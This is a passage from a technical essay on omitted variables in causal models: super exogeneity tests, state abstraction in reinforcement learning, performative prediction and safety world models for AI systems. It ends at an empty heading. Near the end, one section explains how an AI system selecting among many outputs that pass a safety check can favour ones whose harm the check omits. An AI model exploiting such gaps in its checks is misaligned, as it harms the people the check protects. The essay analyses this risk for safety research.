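Causal sufficiency and super exogeneity do not imply each other. Causal sufficiency is a property of a whole set of variables in a given population, whereas super exogeneity concerns one relationship and a class of changes.

Super exogeneity can hold without causal sufficiency. Suppose a ward assigns doses of a drug by lottery and records each patient's dose, blood level of the drug and nausea. A hidden trait raises both the blood level and nausea, so the three recorded variables are not causally sufficient. The relationships between dose and blood level and between dose and nausea still stay the same if the lottery's odds change. The ward can therefore use the records to choose a dose, but not to predict how much nausea would fall if a second drug lowered the blood level, because the hidden trait confounds the relationship between blood level and nausea.

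Lucas's inflation example is the opposite case. Expected inflation is constant while average inflation stays at 2%. Causal sufficiency allows constant causes to be omitted, so a model of inflation and output is causally sufficient without expected inflation. The model's slope of 0.5 correctly predicts the effect of an unexpected burst of inflation. But inflation is not super exogenous with respect to changes in its average, because a policy that changes the average eventually changes expected inflation too.

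Including expected inflation in the model would make the relationship invariant to changes in average inflation, but it would still change if inflation became more or less erratic, because that alters b. Economists would then need data on what people expect. Leamer called for a serious effort to measure expectations directly, and said his colleagues had been amused by the suggestion.

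## How well tests of super exogeneity work

If X is super exogenous, the relationship between X and Y stays the same under certain changes in the process that generates X. Econometricians test this by finding the dates when that process changed, then checking whether the relationship between X and Y changed at the same dates.

A shift in the model of X that coincides with a shift in the model of Y given X is evidence against super exogeneity. For example, when the doctors who compensate for clearance all start prescribing two units more, the average dose and the regression line of blood level on dose shift in the same week. The regression would not shift if it also included clearance.

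Early tests of this kind required the analyst to know already when X had shifted. Hendry and Santos's procedure finds those dates automatically.

### An indicator for every observation

An impulse indicator is a variable that equals 1 at one date and 0 at all others. Adding one to a regression has the same effect on the other coefficients as deleting the observation at that date. The indicator's own coefficient measures how far that observation is from the value predicted from the rest of the data.

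The test has three steps:

1. Fit the marginal model, which predicts X from past values of X and Y, with an indicator for every observation. A regression can't have more variables than observations, so add the first half of the indicators, note which are significant, and replace them with the second half. Then put all the significant ones in together and keep those that are still significant.
2. Add the indicators that survive to the conditional model of Y given X.
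3. Test whether their coefficients in the conditional model are all zero. If they are not, reject super exogeneity.

With 100 observations and a significance level of 1%, the first step keeps about one indicator by chance, which is roughly equivalent to losing one observation. The analyst should not search for indicators in the conditional model beforehand, because they could absorb the shifts that the test is meant to find.

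False alarms are not a serious problem. In simulations with more than 100 observations where super exogeneity held, the test rejected it about as often as the chosen significance level implies, even when X's average shifted a long way or its variance rose tenfold.

### Changes that leave the averages alone

The test can miss very large changes if they do not affect averages. Suppose a variable follows

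yₜ = 2 + 0.5yₜ₋₁ + noise

so that its long-run average is 4. If the equation changes to yₜ = 0.8 + 0.8yₜ₋₁ + noise, the average is still 4. A forecaster who keeps using the old equation makes an extra error of 0.3(yₜ₋₁ − 4), which averages zero. If instead only the intercept changes, from 2 to 2.5, the average moves to 5 and the old forecasts are too low by 0.5 on average, period after period.

Hendry and Santos simulated 100 observations of a two-variable system of this type, with a change three-quarters of the way through. They first changed every coefficient and moved the intercepts by about 100 standard deviations of the noise or more, choosing the values so that both long-run averages stayed the same. A standard test for constant parameters detected this less than 15% of the time. They then changed only the intercepts, by five standard deviations, which shifted the long-run averages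 by about 6 and 16 standard deviations. The test detected this almost every time, even when the change lasted a single period. The results were similar for conditional models.

When the doctors became less consistent, the regression slope and the risk of a toxic level both rose, but the change is hard to detect because the average dose and the average level didn't move. Impulse indicators can pick up some changes in variance, because a more variable X produces more extreme values. Hendry and Santos calculate that the first step would find about 25% of the relevant dates if the variance of X doubled, and about 90% if it rose tenfold. The variance of the doses went up 2.5 times, which is much closer to the first case.

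### Detection rates

Hendry and Santos measured how often the test detects a real failure by simulating a system in which the slope of Y on X within any period is 2, but raising the average of X by one unit raises the average of Y by less than 2. That increase is 1.75 in the mildest violation and 0.75 in the most severe. The average of X shifts for the last 50 of 300 observations, and both stages of the test use a 5% significance level.

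| Shift in X, in standard deviations | True effect 0.75 | True effect 1 | True effect 1.5 | True effect 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 97% | 94% | 53% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 99% | 92% | 34% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

For the mildest violation and the smallest shift, the test's detection rate is 5%, no higher than its false-alarm rate. Most of the difficulty is in the first stage, which has to find the dates of the shift. A shift of one standard deviation with a true effect of 1 moves the regression line exactly as far as a shift of four standard deviations with a true effect of 1.75. The test detects the first 15% of the time and the second 97% of the time, because it can only check the dates found in the first stage. In a separate simulation with 100 observations and a shift lasting 20 consecutive dates, the first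 stage found only 5% of those dates when the shift was one standard deviation, 53% when it was three and 99% when it was five.

The test can detect a violation more often when the shift is shorter. For the mildest violation and a shift of three standard deviations, the detection rate was 80% when the shift lasted for 25 observations, compared with 65% when it lasted for 50. The test uses a separate indicator for every shifted observation, so a longer shift means testing more coefficients at once, which makes the test less sensitive.

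### Money demand in Britain

Hendry and Santos applied the test to the British public's demand for M1, a narrow measure of money, using quarterly data from 1964 to 1989. Their conditional model explains the amount of money people hold, adjusted for prices, using total spending, inflation and the interest rate people give up by holding money. All three changed a great deal in the 1970s, so the data should contain shifts the test can use.

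At a significance level of 1%, the models of the three explanatory variables kept ten indicators, compared with about three expected by chance. These ten were not jointly significant when added to the money-demand equation, so the test did not reject super exogeneity. At 2.5%, the models kept 37 indicators, compared with about eight expected by chance, and the test narrowly rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level. Hendry and Santos suggest that this rejection may partly reflect the few remaining degrees of freedom, and they conclude that there is minimal evidence against super exogeneity.

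If that is right, people did not change how they decided on their money holdings, even though the processes behind spending, inflation and interest rates changed considerably. So they can't have formed expectations from those processes in the way the Lucas critique supposes. Hendry and Santos suggest that people may have expected the next quarter to be like the current one, which is a sensible rule when shifts are unpredictable.

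The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because the conclusion depended on a significance level that the analyst chooses and the sample was small. In the simulations with 100 observations, the test detected the mildest violation only 11% of the time after a shift of three standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest dependence in the British data.

Only one quarter, the second of 1973, had an indicator both in the money-demand equation and in a model of an explanatory variable. Britain introduced value-added tax in that quarter. An event like this can affect X and Y separately, so indicators for the same date in both models don't prove that the change in X altered the relationship.

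### A policy model that fails when policy changes

Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, connect the test to omitted variables. In their model economy, a central bank sets the interest rate z to influence demand x, which influences inflation y:

yₜ = γ₀ + γ₁xₜ + γ₂w₁,ₜ + noise

xₜ = β₀ + β₁zₜ₋₁ + β₂w₂,ₜ + noise

Here w₁ stands for other influences on inflation, such as world prices, and w₂ for other influences on demand. The bank's own model leaves out both. It estimates a slope λ₁ for the effect of demand on inflation and a slope θ₁ for the effect of the interest rate on demand. If the bank raises the interest rate by δ, one part of its forecast error is

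(γ₁β₁ − λ₁θ₁)(z − μ + δ)

where μ is the previous average interest rate. Before the policy change, δ is zero and z − μ averages zero, so the wrong slopes cause no error on average. Afterwards the error averages (γ₁β₁ − λ₁θ₁)δ. The policy change itself can therefore make the forecasts fail, even if nothing else in the economy changes.

For example, let γ₁ = 1, β₁ = −1 and β₂ = 1, and suppose the bank has tended to raise the interest rate when it expected other influences to push up demand. If each extra point on the interest rate went with half a point more of w₂, the bank's estimate of θ₁ is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. It will believe it must raise the average interest rate by two points to lower inflation by one, but inflation will actually fall by two. This is the same omitted-variable bias as in the dose example, but here the bank could have had a warning of it. If the bank had raised the average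 interest rate by two points earlier, the line relating demand to the interest rate would have dropped by one point when the higher rate took effect.

Castle and colleagues also simulate their model, but the simulation separates the causes less clearly than the algebra does. Even in the version they describe as having no other shift in averages, the economy's coefficients change at the same time as the interest rate. With the values they list, average inflation would have risen from 6 to 7.5 without any policy change. They then apply their test to a longer artificial series with two policy changes. The test strongly rejects invariance using only data from before the second change, so a bank in that position would have known in advance not to trust its model.

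### Step indicators

Castle and colleagues propose a test that replaces impulses with step indicators, each equal to 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards. One step can represent a lasting shift that would otherwise need dozens of impulses. As with impulses, the investigator first finds the steps in the model of the policy variable, then tests them in the model of the target.

Their simulations use the same kind of violation as those of Hendry and Santos. The table compares the two tests for the mildest violation, with 100 observations and a shift in the last 20.

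| Shift in X, in standard deviations | Impulse test | Step test | Step test if the date is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 3% | 60% | 77% |
| 2.5 | 6% | 74% | 86% |
| 3 | 11% | 82% | 88% |
| 4 | 42% | 91% | 93% |

The step test did much better even though it used a stricter significance level, 1% instead of 2.5%. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 0.6% and 1.1%, whether or not the average or variance of X had shifted. For shifts of three or more standard deviations, the test works almost as well when the analyst doesn't know the date of the shift. The first stage often gets the date slightly wrong, and for shifts of two standard deviations it found the exact date only about 60% of the time, but a nearby date is usually good enough for the second stage.

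The step test also largely removes the first-stage problem described above. In the two cases where the regression line moves equally far, the step test has a detection rate of 91%. The impulse test had rates of 15% and 97% in those cases, with three times as many observations.

Step indicators still miss changes in a slope that don't affect the averages. Multiplicative indicators, which multiply each step by an explanatory variable, can find some of these. In Castle and colleagues' artificial series, multiplicative indicators picked out the ten periods after the first policy change. The estimated response of inflation to the interest rate went from about −0.8 to +0.3 in those periods, while the true response, by the values they list, only weakened from −1 to −0.75. The indicators correctly detected a change but greatly overestimated its size, probably because the average of inflation had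 shifted too.

In the thesis *On Super Exogeneity*, Jawad compares several tests in simulations and finds that power rises significantly when the analyst searches for impulses, steps and changes in trend together.

A test for breaks can also give false alarms if it wrongly assumes weak exogeneity. Bianchi, Khalaf and Urga (2025), in *Weak Exogeneity, Cointegration and Stability Tests*, simulated pairs of drifting variables whose long-run relationship changed once, and tested for a second change. One version of the test assumed that the variables' speed of adjustment and the variance of the noise stayed constant. When weak exogeneity failed, this version falsely detected a second change far more than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with more data. A version that let both change along with the relationship kept the rate close to 5%.

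### Wages in Britain and harvests in Indonesia

Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, use the tests to decide whether a model can leave out a variable that responds to the policy. Suppose X affects Y directly and through a mediator. A model without the mediator gives the correct total effect of changing X if the link from X to the mediator stays the same. A model that includes the mediator but holds it fixed gives only the direct effect. If changing X alters that link, neither model is reliable.

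Their first example is a simple model of the share of British national income paid as wages from 1861 to 2006. It explains the share by its previous value and unemployment, and omits inflation. The step procedure found four shifts in unemployment, ending in 1920, 1929, 1938 and 1977. These shifts were jointly significant (p < 0.001) when added to a model of inflation given unemployment. The relationship between unemployment and inflation had therefore changed when unemployment shifted, so the simple model is a poor guide to how lower unemployment would affect the wage share.

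In their second example, Hendry and Pretis estimate how more variable temperatures would affect the growth of Indonesian agriculture, using data from 1962 to 2012. Holding rainfall fixed, an increase of two standard deviations in temperature variability lowers annual growth by 1.7 percentage points. The estimated reduction is 2.6 points when rainfall is left out, and also in a larger model where rainfall decreases as temperatures become more variable. Using impulse indicators, they found four unusual years for temperature variability, which had no significant effect on its relationship with rainfall (p = 0.41). They therefore prefer the larger estimate.

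The Indonesian result is much less secure than the British one. With 51 years and a significance level of 5%, two or three of the four unusual years could be due to chance. A test based on four single years also has limited power to detect a problem. As Hendry and Pretis acknowledge, it is also difficult to establish that temperature variability causes the change in rainfall.

Both examples require data on the variable the simple model leaves out. If nobody recorded rainfall, the analyst could not test its link with temperature directly, but could still test whether the relationship between temperature and harvests had shifted, which might reveal a change in rainfall. Hendry and Pretis note that this check doesn't work if the missing variable averages zero and is uncorrelated with everything in the model.

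### Policies without a precedent

The test can't detect a failure of super exogeneity unless X has shifted in the sample. When Castle and colleagues simulated samples of 50 observations in which X never shifted, the first stage kept no indicators in 29% of the samples, so the second stage could not be run. In the other samples, the indicators marked only chance fluctuations. For example, the ward whose patients' bodies would adapt to a doubled dose would pass the test or produce no result.

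Even when the data contain past shifts, passing a test is evidence only about similar shifts. Decades of ordinary movements in interest rates don't show how an economy will respond when rates are near zero and the central bank buys bonds instead, which Hendry and Pretis describe as a different transmission mechanism. Similarly, the British money data end in 1989 because several large building societies then became banks. Their deposits had not counted as M1, so the conversions greatly changed the measured quantity of money, in a way that no test on the earlier data could have predicted.

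Chevillon and Kurita (2023), in *What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures?*, use a much longer record. They estimate long-run relationships between world output, consumption, atmospheric carbon dioxide and temperature from the years 1000 to 2008, and argue that relationships which remained stable through the Industrial Revolution should be immune to the Lucas critique. The Industrial Revolution was a large shift, but they also point out that history contains hardly any policies to reduce carbon emissions, at least until recent decades. They estimate from the model that keeping temperatures near their 1900 level by restricting output and consumption would have reduced world output in 2008 by about 75%. Nobody has ever deliberately cut output on that scale, so their data contain no comparable shift against which to test this prediction.

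## Omitted variables when the model's outputs act on the world

An AI system that chooses doses or drives a car acts on the world with every output, whereas central banks change interest rates rarely enough for economists to study each change. The system can also produce outputs that nobody has tried before. Let A be the system's output and Y the outcome that a model predicts. Omitting a variable can bias the model's estimate of P(y | do(a)), depending on how the variable is related to A and Y.

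### Four kinds of omitted variable

Suppose an AI system chooses the dose A of a drug, and the model predicts nausea Y.

| Omitted variable | Example | Does the omission bias the predicted effect of A on Y? | Earlier criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause of A and Y | Clearance rate, if doctors chose the recorded doses | Yes, unless included variables block the path through it | Causal sufficiency, back-door criterion |
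| Mediator between A and Y | Blood level | Not while it responds to A as before | Invariance, as in super exogeneity |
| Modifier of the effect | Whether patients eat before taking the drug | Not on average in the same population | Causal completeness, invariance |
| Harmed quantity that no included variable tracks | Hearing | No | None |

Letting an AI system choose the doses can remove confounding from future records if the analyst adjusts for all the system's inputs. However, a world model fitted to older records still has the bias that the doctors' choices produced. Future records can still be confounded if the system reads clinical notes that the model leaves out, because the notes may contain clues to how quickly a patient clears the drug.

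A modifier changes the size of an effect without affecting the model's output. Suppose each unit of dose raises the blood level by 1 in patients who have eaten and by 3 in those who haven't, and half have eaten. A model that omits meals correctly gives an average effect of 2. If the hospital moves the doses to before breakfast, the average effect becomes 3 and the model is wrong.

Omitting the harmed quantity, by contrast, causes no error in any prediction about Y. If the drug damages hearing, and hearing affects neither dose nor nausea, then d-separation permits the omission and causal sufficiency still holds. A Markov blanket of nausea doesn't need to include hearing either, and the various kinds of exogeneity concern parameters unrelated to hearing. All these criteria determine whether a variable can be omitted without making the answer to an already chosen question wrong. A limit on the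 blood level would protect hearing if the damage depended only on that level, but a limit on nausea might not.

### When a mediator starts to respond differently

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but the estimate may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

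Other drivers' behaviour is a mediator here. Let A be the extra gap, in seconds, that the car leaves in front of it, M the number of times per hour that other drivers cut in, and Y the number of near misses per 1,000 hours:

M = 2 + kA

Y = 20 − 4A + 2M

The gap itself makes driving safer, but it also leads more people to cut in. At first k is 0.5, and substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 24 − 3A. A model without M therefore correctly predicts that a two-second gap reduces near misses from 24 to 18. Suppose drivers then learn that these cars always give way, and k rises to 3. The relationship becomes Y = 24 + 2A, so a two-second gap increases near misses to 28 and the safest extra gap is zero.

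Adding cut-ins to the model would not have prevented the error if the modeller kept the old value of k. But it would have made the change easier to notice, because cut-ins are much more common than near misses. The second equation also stays correct, so the modeller would have to re-estimate only the first.

Several studies suggest that drivers treat automated cars differently from human-driven ones. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, gave an eleven-item questionnaire to people in China and South Korea, who reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated car, which the experimenters attributed to drivers exploiting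 its defensive style. It also reviews two studies that found shorter following times behind automated cars.

People may follow a car closely because its smooth driving makes them comfortable, rather than out of aggression. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports a dispute over this. Some researchers argue that drivers respond to how much they trust the technology, not to how the car drives. If so, k could change after a widely reported crash even if the cars' software stayed the same.

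These studies mostly compare reactions to two kinds of car, but the danger in the example comes from those reactions changing over the years. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), no large-scale data track such interactions over time as the share of automated cars varies. Few traffic simulations model the adaptation. Growing aggression is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast k changes.

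### State variables that actions cannot influence

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, have developed criteria for omitting variables when the system acts on the world. They usually work with a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action at each step and receives a reward, and the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward from following it.

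Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into two parts, x and e. They call x exogenous if

P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | x, e, a)

where primes mark the next step. The first factor means that neither the action nor the rest of the state helps to predict x′ once x is known. In economists' terms, they do not Granger-cause it. In a mobile phone network, for example, a controller can adjust the equipment but can't affect how many customers turn up for a concert.

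The variable x may still affect e, so it can't always be dropped. What Dietterich and colleagues drop is part of the reward. If the reward is a sum of one term that depends only on x and another that depends on x, e and a, the value of the best policy splits in the same way:

V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

No policy can change V_exo, so a policy that is optimal for the second term alone is optimal for the whole problem. Removing V_exo can also make learning much faster, because the system no longer has to average away variation that its actions didn't cause.

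Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, use a stricter condition that lets the modeller drop the variable itself:

P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | e, a)

The two parts must also start out independent. In their example, a robot walks through a park while its camera records ducks on a pond. The ducks move in predictable patterns, but the robot doesn't affect them and they don't affect its position or task.

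Weather meets the first condition for a self-driving car but not the second, because rain affects braking. Other drivers' aggressiveness might meet both conditions in a week of data from quiet roads but neither in a decade of data from busy ones.

### A two-day decision process

In the following example, dropping a reward term preserves the ranking of actions but not the probability of harm. An AI system chooses between a full dose and a half dose on each of two days. The patient's blood level is either normal or high.

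| Level today | Dose | Chance of harm from treatment today | Level tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Full | 0.2% | High with probability 1/2 |
| Normal | Half | 1% (too little of the drug) | Normal |
| High | Full | 4% | High |
| High | Half | 0.5% | Normal |

The ward may also have an outbreak of infection, which harms a patient with probability 3% on each day it lasts. An outbreak continues to the next day with probability 1/2, and a new one starts with probability 1/10. Doses don't affect outbreaks, and outbreaks don't affect blood levels.

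The reward is minus the number of harmful events, so the system works backwards to minimise their expected number. On the second day, the full dose is better at a normal level (0.2%) and the half dose at a high level (0.5%). On the first day, with a normal level, the expected harm from treatment is

full dose: 0.2% + ½(0.2%) + ½(0.5%) = 0.55%

half dose: 1% + 0.2% = 1.2%

Infection adds 3% + ½(3%) = 4.5% to both figures if there is an outbreak on the first day, and 0.3% if there isn't.

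| First dose | Model without outbreaks | No outbreak on day 1 | Outbreak on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.55% | 0.85% | 5.05% |
| Half | 1.2% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

The full dose is better by 0.65 percentage points in every column, so the model without outbreaks is good enough for choosing doses. But if the specification allows a 1% chance of harm, a check using that model would pass the full dose during an outbreak, when the actual chance of harm is about 5%.

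Because it may seem unfair to blame the AI system for infections, a specification could instead limit how much harm the system adds compared with a default action. The outbreak's effect would then cancel out of the comparison, but only because the harm from infections and the harm from dosing are additive. If a full dose harmed 3% of patients with normal levels during an outbreak instead of 0.2%, the half dose would be better during outbreaks, and the model that omits outbreaks would also rank the doses incorrectly.

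### Bisimulation

Bisimulation gives a more general rule for merging states. Two states s₁ and s₂ may be in the same class if, for every action a,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

and, for every class C,

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summing over the states s′ in C

where R is the expected reward. In the words of *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), every action must yield "the same immediate reward and the same next-state law" once distinctions within classes are forgotten. A variable can be omitted if states that differ only in that variable always belong to the same class. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman called this a model-irrelevance abstraction in 2006. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates it with a room of dirty dishes, where a model needs to include where the dishes are and how dirty they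 are, but not the wallpaper.

In the ward, the model can omit the outbreak if the reward counts only harm from treatment. If the reward counts all harm, the model needs the outbreak, because patients with a normal level during an outbreak are not equivalent to those with a normal level at another time. Their chances of harm today differ by 3 percentage points. The model can omit the colour of the walls under either reward.

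If the reward counts every harmful event that the specification covers, bisimulation preserves the absolute amount of expected harm. On the last day, merged states have the same reward for each action, so their expected harm is equal. On the day before, they also have the same chances of moving into each class, so their expected harm over both days is equal, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. To preserve the probability that harm ever happens, the modeller can end the process at the first harmful event and count only that event. The argument applies to policies that treat merged states alike. If the AI system chose doses by the colour of the walls, a model that omitted the colour could not represent its policy.

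Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five kinds of abstraction from the 2006 work, which preserve less and less. When the reward is minus the harm, they differ in what they offer a safety bound:

| What the reduced model preserves | Does the best plan in it stay best? | Does it give the right amount of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes, for every policy it can represent |
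| Value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes, for every policy it can represent |
| Value of each action, if all later actions are optimal | Yes | Only if later actions are optimal |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Only for the best policy |
| Best action | Not always | No |

A safety bound concerns the policy the AI system actually follows, which may not be the best one, so in general only the first two kinds are enough. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) notes that researchers had studied abstractions extensively for learning policies but hardly at all for estimating how well a given policy would do, and derives separate conditions for that task.

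Few real states are exactly equivalent. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study merging states that are only similar. Small errors can add up over a long period, however. If the reduced model's probabilities for the next class are wrong by up to δ at each step, its probability of reaching a harmful state within H steps can be wrong by up to

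1 − (1 − δ)^H

With δ = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is 63 percentage points. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) shows that states are close to equivalent on average when certain measurable errors are small, which gives a way to check a learned model. Because the guarantee is only on average, the reduced model can still be badly wrong in a rare state.

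Efroni and colleagues point out another weakness of bisimulation, which is that it merges all states into one if the reward is the same everywhere. They were concerned about robots that have not yet found a reward, but a safety record without any accidents would have the same effect. An analyst who concluded from such a record that harm is impossible could justify omitting every variable.

### Performative prediction

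A prediction can change what it predicts even when nobody intends it to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues represent such effects with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution the data follow after the bank deploys a model with parameters θ. They compare D(θ) to the result of an intervention do(θ). If borrowers or drivers react to the model, D(θ) includes their reactions even if the model omits them.

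A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces itself, so that retraining on those data gives the same model again. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on its own data. The two can differ, as an example with a biased coin shows. A feature X is 1 or −1, and

P(Y = 1 | X) = ½ + 0.2X + 0.25θX

The model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The term 0.25θX is the effect of the prediction on the outcome.

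Before anyone deploys a model, θ is in effect 0, and fitting a model to the data gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model changes the data, so retraining gives 0.25, then 0.2625, and eventually settles at about 0.267. When X = 1, this stable model predicts a probability of 76.7%, which is also the true probability once people act on the prediction. The optimal model has θ = 0.4 and predicts 90% when the truth is 80%. Its squared error is still lower (0.170 compared with 0.179) because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes less random. Minimising loss can therefore favour a model because of how it changes outcomes.

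Retraining settled down here because outcomes responded only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in θ, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, and γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature in θ. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 1 or more, or if no such β or γ exists, retraining can fail to converge.

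The cars illustrate both possibilities. Suppose the developer sets the extra gap each year to half a second for every cut-in per hour recorded the year before. With k = 0.5, cut-ins rise from 2 to 2.5 per hour and eventually settle at about 2.7. With k = 3, they rise from 2 to 5, then 9.5, then 16.25, and the gap keeps growing too.

The condition also fails when people act on a threshold. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no stable model exists. Thresholds are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a 2025 study of Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumped for students whose predicted probability fell below the cutoff for extra help.

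Stable models can be hard to find even when they exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the ratio is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, even with a quadratic loss and linear responses.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. In the threshold example, predicting 0.5 half of the time and 0.49 the other half is almost stable, because the outcomes are evenly split and no fixed prediction does noticeably better. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that the models produced by any such algorithm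 form a stable mixture, no matter how people respond to the predictions.

The second result in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of models needed to find such a mixture from a power of 1/ε to roughly d log(1/ε) deployments, where ε now stands for the permitted error and d is the number of parameters. The paper also calls the usual assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice".

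These results have two drawbacks for safety. A stable model can be accurate while people come to harm, as with the self-fulfilling medical predictions mentioned earlier. The methods also require deploying models to observe how people respond, so they can't provide a guarantee before the first deployment. The original framework further assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. Drivers who gradually learn to exploit cautious cars violate this assumption, although Farina and Perdomo extend their first result to responses that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

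Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, come closer to a safety bound. Conformal prediction gives a set of outcomes that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, if new cases come from the same distribution as past ones. They ask whether this guarantee can hold at a stable model. They let L be the largest change in the probability of any event per unit change in the model.

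If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, or 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee coverage in every such environment, unless it gives the useless answer that any outcome is possible.

Their proof compares two worlds. In one, the probability of an event is always one percentage point above the model's prediction, up to 99%. In the other, it is one point below, down to 1%. For any given model, the two worlds produce almost the same data, but repeated retraining moves the prediction to 99% in one and 1% in the other. For any fixed amount of data, replacing the one-point gap with a small enough one makes the worlds impossible to tell apart.

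This is a worst case, and many environments with L above 1 may be harmless. But the positive result covers only the stable model, not the people affected while the system is still changing. A developer would also need to know L in advance. In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any credit score. The first factor is a causal effect that somebody has to estimate.

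### Choosing among outputs that pass the check

An AI system may generate many possible outputs and choose one, which can make an omitted variable much more harmful. Suppose 1,000 driving policies pass a check that limits the car's own collisions but omits the danger the car creates for others, for example by forcing them to brake. Suppose also that this danger is normally distributed across the 1,000 policies and is measured in standard deviations from its average.

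A policy picked at random has an omitted danger of 0 on average. But suppose the system selects for short journeys, and some of these policies are faster than the rest because they force others to brake. The fastest policy's omitted danger is then the largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, which averages about 3.2.

Usually the objective depends on other things too. If time saved and omitted danger are jointly normal with correlation r, the average omitted danger of the chosen policy is r times the average maximum:

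| Candidates | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The effect on a safety bound can be large. Suppose serious accidents occur when the omitted danger exceeds 3. Only 0.13% of candidates exceed 3, so a bound of 1% is correct for a policy picked at random. For the fastest of 1,000 candidates, the probability of exceeding 3 is about 74% if r = 1 and about 6% if r = 0.5.

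The check can itself raise the correlation between time saved and the omitted part. Suppose a policy saves time partly by taking risks with the car, which the check measures, and partly by forcing others to brake, which it doesn't. If these two parts are independent and vary equally, the correlation between total time saved and the omitted part is 0.71. If the check then rejects every policy that takes more than average risk with the car, the correlation among the remaining policies rises to 0.86. The measured part now varies much less, so differences in time saved depend more on the omitted part.

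Dalrymple and colleagues note that AI systems have already shown gaps between what developers specify and what they intend. By the selection argument, such a gap can matter more as a system gets better at searching, even if a typical output does no harm.

The argument does not always apply. If the objective is unrelated to the omitted effect, the chosen output is no worse than a random one, and if the two are negatively correlated, it is better. The argument also requires the system to have some information about the omitted effect. A system that ranks candidates using only the checker's own world model can't rank policies higher for a benefit that the model doesn't contain. A system trained on real journeys, or with a richer model than the checker's, can do so without representing the danger to others, because it only has to identify which policies are fast.

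The number of candidates matters less if they are similar. If the omitted effects of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.99, the largest of 1,000 effects is 0.3 on average instead of 3.2. Extreme values are also larger if the effects have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and smaller if physical limits cap them.

A check that assumes the worst possible omitted effect remains valid however the system selects a policy. If the omitted danger can never exceed 4, and the check assumes a danger of 4 for every candidate, then any policy that passes is safe. However, such a check would also reject many safe policies.

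## Whether a safety world model can be shown to meet these criteria

The world model in a safety proof leaves variables out, so anyone relying on the proof needs a reason to think the omissions are harmless. In defining a guaranteed-safe AI system, Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model should cover all future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and "if feasible" should overapproximate them. A sound overapproximation allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. The model need not be complete, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate.

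Whether a model can be shown to meet these criteria depends largely on what counts as "relevant". The model can leave out hearing if the specification limits only nausea, but if it limits all harm to patients, the modeller has to know every route from a dose to any kind of harm before deciding what to leave out.

### What the framework requires

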